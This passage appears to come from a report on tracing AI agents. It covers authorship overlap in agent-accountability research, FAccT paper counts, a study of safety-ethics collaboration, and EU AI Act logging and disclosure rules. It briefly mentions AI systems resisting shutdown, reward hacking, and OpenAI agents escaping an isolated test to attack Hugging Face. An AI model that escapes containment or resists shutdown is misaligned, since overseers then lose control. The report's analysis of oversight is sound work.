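The paper also drew on both fields. Its keywords include "safety" and "FATE", which stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The authors warned against hype that ignores a model's failures and against understating what models could do. They presented most of the harms as extensions of familiar FATE topics, such as the concentration of power, and discussed reward hacking and instrumental goals separately. Readers at FAccT could therefore accept much of the argument without believing that AI systems might resist being shut down.

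Three of the authors, Alan Chan, Nitarshan Rajkumar and David Krueger, also co-wrote the 2024 paper *Visibility into AI Agents* with nine others. Chan and three of his co-authors on that paper worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI.

Overlapping authorship also explains some of the apparent uptake. Noam Kolt, who recommended identifiers, logs and live monitoring in his article on agency law, was one of the 12. He also worked with Chan on a follow-up paper, *IDs for AI Systems*, and Kevin Wei, another of the 12, worked with Chan on a second, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. These works developed the proposals considerably, but they are not evidence that anyone outside the original group had adopted them.

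The first AI Agent Index, which used the four characteristics of agency to choose its agents, is a similar case. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, had written a 2024 FAccT paper on audits with at least five of the same 12 people. Bent's attempt to build on the four characteristics is better evidence of wider influence. So is Timaite and Castelle's rebuttal of them, since researchers usually rebut work that has already drawn attention.

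### Agents on the FAccT programme

Paper titles give a rough idea of how much attention agents received at FAccT. The table shows how many titles contain "AI agent", "AI agents" or "agentic" and, for comparison, how many mention audits. The figures for 2024 and 2025 include papers presented at the conference but not published in its proceedings.

| Year | Accepted papers | Titles about AI agents | Titles about audits |
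|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 175 | 1 | At least 8 |
| 2025 | About 217 | 0 | At least 9 |
| 2026 | 325 | At least 1 | Not counted |

*Visibility into AI Agents* is the only match for this topic in FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2024. Audits were a much more established subject, and *Auditing Work*, about New York City's hiring law, won a best paper award that year.

FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2025 has no matching titles, although four titles use "agent" for some kind of software. One concerns implicit biases in the decisions of agents based on language models, which are close to what "AI agent" usually means. The other three concern moral decisions in teams of people and agents, the effect of agents' stated reasons on conformity online, and the psychological risks of conversational agents. These four make up less than 2 per cent of the titles, while more than 20 titles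 contain "bias" or "biases".

Counting titles misses some relevant work. Two papers on the 2024 list, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* and *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, seem to be about systems that could act for people, but neither passes the test. A paper may also discuss agents at length without mentioning them in its title. The count is therefore good evidence that agents were not a major theme in 2024 or 2025, but it doesn't reliably show how many papers discussed them.

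Publication schedules also delay researchers' response to new technology. Papers for the 2026 conference were due by 13 January, more than five months before the event. If the schedule for 2025 was similar, most authors had finished writing before that year's wave of agent releases.

The figure for 2026 is a minimum. It counts one title, the 2025 AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues, which appeared in the 2026 proceedings. FAccT (2026) reported 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before, so the number of papers on agents could have risen even if their share had not. It divided the accepted papers into six areas, the largest being evaluation, with 115. None of the six was specifically about agents, so these figures don't measure how much attention agents received.

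FAccT's 2026 call for papers invited research on "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing". The 2024 audit paper by Casper and others included several authors from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour. A rule against safety research is therefore unlikely to explain the small number of titles about agents.

At AIES in 2025, Bent wrote about what the word "agent" should mean, as did Timaite and Castelle in a separate paper. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked how an auditor could examine a system's stated reasons. None of these papers was mainly about identifiers or logs.

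Fairness researchers also took the subject to other conferences. In April 2026, Tang, Ganesh and colleagues held a workshop called *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Several of the eight organisers, including Miriam Rateike and Golnoosh Farnadi, had published at FAccT.

### Uptake in safety and governance

Safety and governance researchers were more interested in the tracing mechanisms. In May 2026, AI companies, government institutes, academics and civil society groups met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting document, which also listed traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

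The participants wanted infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents so that people could trace agents' actions. They divided responsibility for managing agents' risks among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, because none could make agents safe alone. They acknowledged that some of the ten principles had much better evidence behind them than others. Research was still under way on groups of interacting agents and on agents assembled from several suppliers' parts.

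Some of the same people were involved again. Alan Chan contributed, Casper was one of three lead writers, and Tegan Maharaj, who had helped direct the 2023 paper, sat on the steering committee. The ideas could plausibly have spread through them, but this does not prove that the principle of traceable identity came from the FAccT papers. The NIST design principle that Azarang quotes was already similar, and people in computer security could have reached the same conclusion about agents without reading either paper.

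The reasons for tracing agents had also changed somewhat. In 2023, Chan and colleagues wanted to protect communities from harm and from losing control over their own decisions. The Singapore participants shared the concern about harm, but they also argued that progress on reliability and security would help adoption, because doubts about both were discouraging businesses from using agents. The two aims can conflict in the design of an identifier. Proof that the owner authorised the agent is enough to reassure the kitchenware shop's bank, but the 40 customers whose addresses leaked would also need a way to find out that an agent was involved.

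Safety researchers care about more than businesses and distant catastrophes. The priorities agreed in Singapore also covered sexual abuse imagery and harm to users' mental health, two problems that already existed.

### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

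The study classified each paper by its keywords. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, and one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics. A paper with both was mixed, even if it had nine safety keywords and only one ethics keyword. The study classified authors the same way, based on all their papers, and examined the collaborations of authors with at least two papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
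|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

Their main finding is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same field. But just over half of the authors in the network were mixed, and the main figure seems to leave out all collaborations with them. This follows from two other percentages in the paper. Pure safety authors had 73.5 per cent of their collaborations with one another, and pure ethics authors had 68.2 per cent. If both percentages exclude mixed authors, then for every 1,000 collaborations within safety there were about 361 between the two fields and 773 within ethics. The share within a single field is then

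(1,000 + 773) / (1,000 + 773 + 361) ≈ 0.831

which matches the main figure.

Roytburg and Miller therefore show only that researchers who work solely on safety seldom write papers with researchers who work solely on ethics. If these 2,236 people had chosen their co-authors at random, about half of their collaborations would have been within one field, so the separation is real. But the figure leaves out the 2,328 mixed authors, who are the most likely to connect the fields. Some of them may have only a weak connection to one field, since a single keyword was enough to classify an author as mixed.

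The links between the fields also depend on relatively few people and papers. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7 per cent. The early work on tracing agents has a similar weakness, because Chan, Kolt, Wei and a few others wrote much of it.

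Nine of the 12 conferences were general ones on AI, machine learning or language processing. The others were FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. The study excluded preprints and, because it drew on conferences, also left out law journals and policy reports. It would have missed Kolt's article on agency law, South's white paper on identity and most of METR's work, so it cannot show how far the proposals for tracing agents had spread.

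Researchers can also read one another's work without writing together. Timaite and Castelle, for example, engaged closely with the 2023 paper but did not co-write it. A study of citations would show more of this influence, but Roytburg and Miller chose not to use citations because they are a noisy sign of how researchers receive an idea. Someone may cite a paper only to dismiss it.

### Beliefs about capability

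Uptake may have been uneven because the two fields expected different things of the technology. A researcher who expects most agents to fail has little reason to design identifiers for millions of them. Raji and colleagues had already drawn attention to such failures in deployed AI systems. Safety researchers were more willing to prepare for systems that did not exist yet.

If this were the main reason, ethics researchers should have become more interested as agents spread. The index at FAccT and the workshop at ICLR in 2026 fit this prediction, but they are only two examples. The Hugging Face attack happened in July 2026, after that year's FAccT, so the 2027 conference is the first that could include research on it. A sharp rise in papers about agents that year would support this explanation, although researchers may also follow the news or funding.

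Doubts about agents cannot have created the wider division, because Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, before companies offered language-model agents to the public. An older disagreement about how powerful AI would become may have contributed to the division.

### Whom research should serve

The other explanation is that the fields disagree about whose problems come first. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that research on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Critics of AI ethics complain that demands such as "justice" are often too vague for engineers to act on. Roytburg and Miller suggest that these disagreements help explain why the fields are separate, but they did not test this, for example by asking researchers why they chose their co-authors.

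The frying pan order shows how such priorities could affect research on agents. A safety researcher might first ask how to keep the sub-agent within its permissions. An ethics researcher might first ask how the customers could find out what had happened and get compensation. Both questions are important, but identifiers and spending limits address the safety researcher's question more directly.

This explanation fits what accountability researchers have published about records. Chappidi and colleagues studied how organisations use records to monitor staff, and Shi and DiFranzo looked for ways for affected people to challenge an agent's action. Both groups asked whom the records served, though neither rejected record-keeping. The ICLR workshop also treated agents as a fairness issue.

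Beliefs about capability probably better explain when researchers became interested in agents, while views about whom research should serve better explain what they studied. The two are hard to separate because the distraction argument assumes that catastrophes are unlikely, which is partly a belief about capability. Someone who expected a catastrophe within a few years could care just as much about disadvantaged people and still choose to work on preventing one.

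The distraction argument is weaker against research on traceability than against work on purely hypothetical systems, because the same log could help a deployer stop a malfunctioning agent and help a customer prove who leaked her address. But the customer would also need a way to use the log, and Shi and DiFranzo rarely found one.

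## What do laws and official standards require?

A legal requirement to keep logs of what AI agents do would help people they harm, such as a customer whose address an agent leaked. The European Union's AI Act will require logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027. Since August 2026, it has required many agents to tell people they are dealing with AI. In the United States, the most recent national commitments are voluntary, and a standard for agents' identity is still in preparation.

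### Agents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers agents, as the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary". The act never uses the word "agent". The Commission decided against adding agentic terms when the EU amended the act in 2026, according to Conventus Law.

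"Deployer" has a different meaning in the act than in most accountability research. The company that offers the purchasing agent under its own name is the "provider", and the kitchenware shop is the "deployer" because it uses the agent for its business. The shop would be both provider and deployer if it had built its own agent.

Some duties concern the model inside the agent. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, partly because of its autonomy or use of tools, and the model's developer must then manage the risks of agentic use. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These duties mostly concern what a model might do rather than records of an agent's actions for a particular customer.

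### Telling people that an agent is acting

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. Exceptions cover cases where this is obvious and some systems used against crime.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these obligations to agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things. In the text approved in July, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will interact with a person, the agent should identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. It should also remind the person instructing it that it is artificial at key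 steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

The guidelines' duty to name the person behind an agent goes further than Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which only requires that people be told they are interacting with AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, so a provider could argue that its agent need not name anyone.

The guidelines exclude background exchanges between machines if the output is not meant to reach a person. Suppose the kitchenware shop were in the EU. If the seller of the frying pans read the sub-agent's messages personally, the sub-agent should have disclosed that it was an AI acting for the shop. If the seller's own software handled the order, the sub-agent probably would not have had to. Either way, Article 50 would not have helped the 40 customers, because the agent sent their addresses to someone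 else and never dealt with the customers directly.

A signed request would not be enough to inform a human seller, because people cannot see a signature in data. The guidelines reject machine-readable marks as the only form of notice, along with statements buried in terms and conditions. They mention verifiable credentials as one way for an agent to disclose its identity. For example, the EU's digital identity wallets could hold proof of who an agent is and what it has permission to do. These credentials are similar to the identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed, but the guidelines present them only as an example of good practice.

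The duty could still change how agents behave. Most of the agents in the 2025 index had no documented practice of disclosing AI by default. Those that deal directly with people in the EU now need one, unless an exception applies. But Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that the people most likely to use AI for fraud are the least likely to label it. The law firm adds that a label does not show who is responsible for the content or what to do if it is wrong.

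### Which agents count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which cover eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
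- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its intended purpose than on its degree of agency. An agent that selects job applicants or decides claims for essential public benefits is normally high-risk, and having a person approve each decision does not by itself change this. The list of high-risk uses does not include purchasing, however much money an agent can spend without approval. It includes pricing life and health insurance, but not setting prices in a shop.

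Providers can exempt a system with a listed use if it does not profile people and, for example, does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A provider could try to exploit this by splitting one hiring decision among several sub-agents that each do something minor. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close this loophole by treating connected agents as a whole. A sub-agent that converts CVs into a standard format would not be exempt if its output materially influenced who got an interview.

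Under the draft, a general-purpose agent would also count as high-risk if its provider presented it as broadly useful and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements promoted them. For example, the purchasing agent could become high-risk if its provider sold it as an assistant for every part of a small business and showed it choosing between job applicants.

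This rule could cover many of the general-purpose agents in the 2025 index, depending on how companies describe them. The rule is sensible because a provider that profits from a wide range of uses should not be able to disclaim responsibility for the risky ones in small print. But a provider could avoid the duties by consistently excluding hiring from its materials. If the shop then used the agent for hiring anyway, it could become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that a business with six employees would struggle to meet.

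The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and invited comments until 23 July. Like the guidelines on disclosure, it is not binding.

### The logs that high-risk agents must keep

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. They must cover events relevant to recognising when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring it in use.

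The act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. A hiring agent's provider could reasonably conclude that it has to record which sub-agent rejected an applicant and what permission that sub-agent relied on, but Article 12 doesn't mention sub-agents or delegated authority.

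*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual technical logs will not meet the Article 12 logging requirement where people and AI work together. These logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for a task or from human oversight that did not happen. For example, a list of tool calls would not show that a recruiter approved every rejection without reading it. The argument is a good guide to what a useful log should contain, but a regulator or court might not share its interpretation of the law.

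Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using their systems to each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Like the 180 days considered earlier, six months would be enough for the frying pan fraud but far too short for the small hiring gap. A regulator could argue that a hiring system's purpose requires a longer period, but data protection law may be a reason for a shorter one.

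A rejected applicant would be in a better position than the shop's customers. Article 26 also requires an organisation to inform people if it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. The applicant would learn that AI was involved, although Article 12 gives her no right to read the log.

Outside checks are weaker. AI in some regulated products needs an independent assessment, but the act lets providers of hiring and benefits systems assess their own compliance. Such a provider could meet its duties without an outside auditor examining a complete run.

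### The delay to 2027 and 2028

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them shortly before most would have taken effect:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

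Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to Legal 500. The Commission had proposed making the new dates depend on the standards, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, but the final law has fixed dates, so companies must comply even if the standards are late again. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an agent, but it gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on their output.

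Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Legal 500 adds that this applies to each type and model. A hiring agent released in November 2027 might therefore never have to keep the required logs if its provider doesn't significantly change its design. But providers often replace the model inside an agent, and it is unclear which replacements would count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits agency, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to the European Commission's May draft.

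### Voluntary commitments and planned standards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could help uncover poor records, but nobody can enforce the accord in court if a company restricts the auditor's access.

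Binding rules in the United States can be much narrower. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only automated hiring tools, and California's AB 316 limits the defenses a company can raise after harm but does not require it to keep logs.

In 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards institute NIST, began a project on how software and AI agents should prove who they are and what they may do. Kurtz and Krawiecka take this as a sign that authoritative American standards are coming. For now, they consider NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework the de facto standard for governing AI in the United States, but point out that it does not list the risks specific to identity. A company could therefore follow the framework and still give ten agents the same credential.

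Singapore has a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles agreed in Singapore in May 2026. Besides traceable identity and auditability, they include least privilege (an agent gets only the access it needs), checks while the agent runs, the ability to interrupt it, and human oversight. The paper describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. It acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

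### Agents that fall between the rules

The largest gap in the EU's rules is ordinary commercial activity. Neither Article 12 nor Article 50 would have required anyone to keep a log of the frying pan order. Data protection law would still apply to the leaked addresses, and the shop could sue, but either case would depend on evidence that the AI Act does not require the provider to collect. The same is true of a pricing agent that slightly overcharges thousands of customers. The Act's list of high-risk uses focuses on sensitive decisions, many of them about individuals, so it is poorly suited to harms that become significant only when added up across a market.

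Another gap is that the act excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that was supposed to stay isolated, and it is unclear whether an escape turns such a test into a real-world one. The separate duties for models with systemic risk may cover some of these cases.

The act also applies to a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output in the EU, but the Commission's guidelines make an exception for incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use. If an American company sells its purchasing agent only in the United States and a sub-agent emails a shopkeeper in Lyon, the company could argue that it had not foreseen this. The argument would be weaker if the agent routinely searched marketplaces worldwide, because contact with Europeans would then be predictable.

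Even where the law clearly applies, an investigator may need records from several countries. If a company in Singapore ran the sub-agent and an American company ran the parent agent, an EU regulator might see only the message that reached Lyon. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that the EU, the United States and China are developing incompatible rules, and that companies managing agents' identities face some conflicts that cannot be reconciled. A shared technical standard would let investigators connect the records, but it could not require a company abroad to hand them over.

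The table compares the main requirements by whether they already bind anyone.

| Measure | Binding in late 2026 | EU duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary or still planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | EU: people must learn that they are dealing with AI, but Article 50 requires no unique ID | Article 12 does not mention an ID for each agent | NIST's project on agent identity; traceable identity in the Singapore Consensus |
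| Logs | EU: none required by Article 50 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Auditability in the Singapore Consensus |
| Monitoring | EU: none required by Article 50 | Monitoring after sale and in use, but no general duty to check each action before it happens | Checks during operation and the ability to interrupt an agent in the Singapore Consensus |
| Outside audits | New York City: yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools | Independent assessment for some regulated products; self-assessment for hiring and benefits systems | An external auditor under the White House accord |
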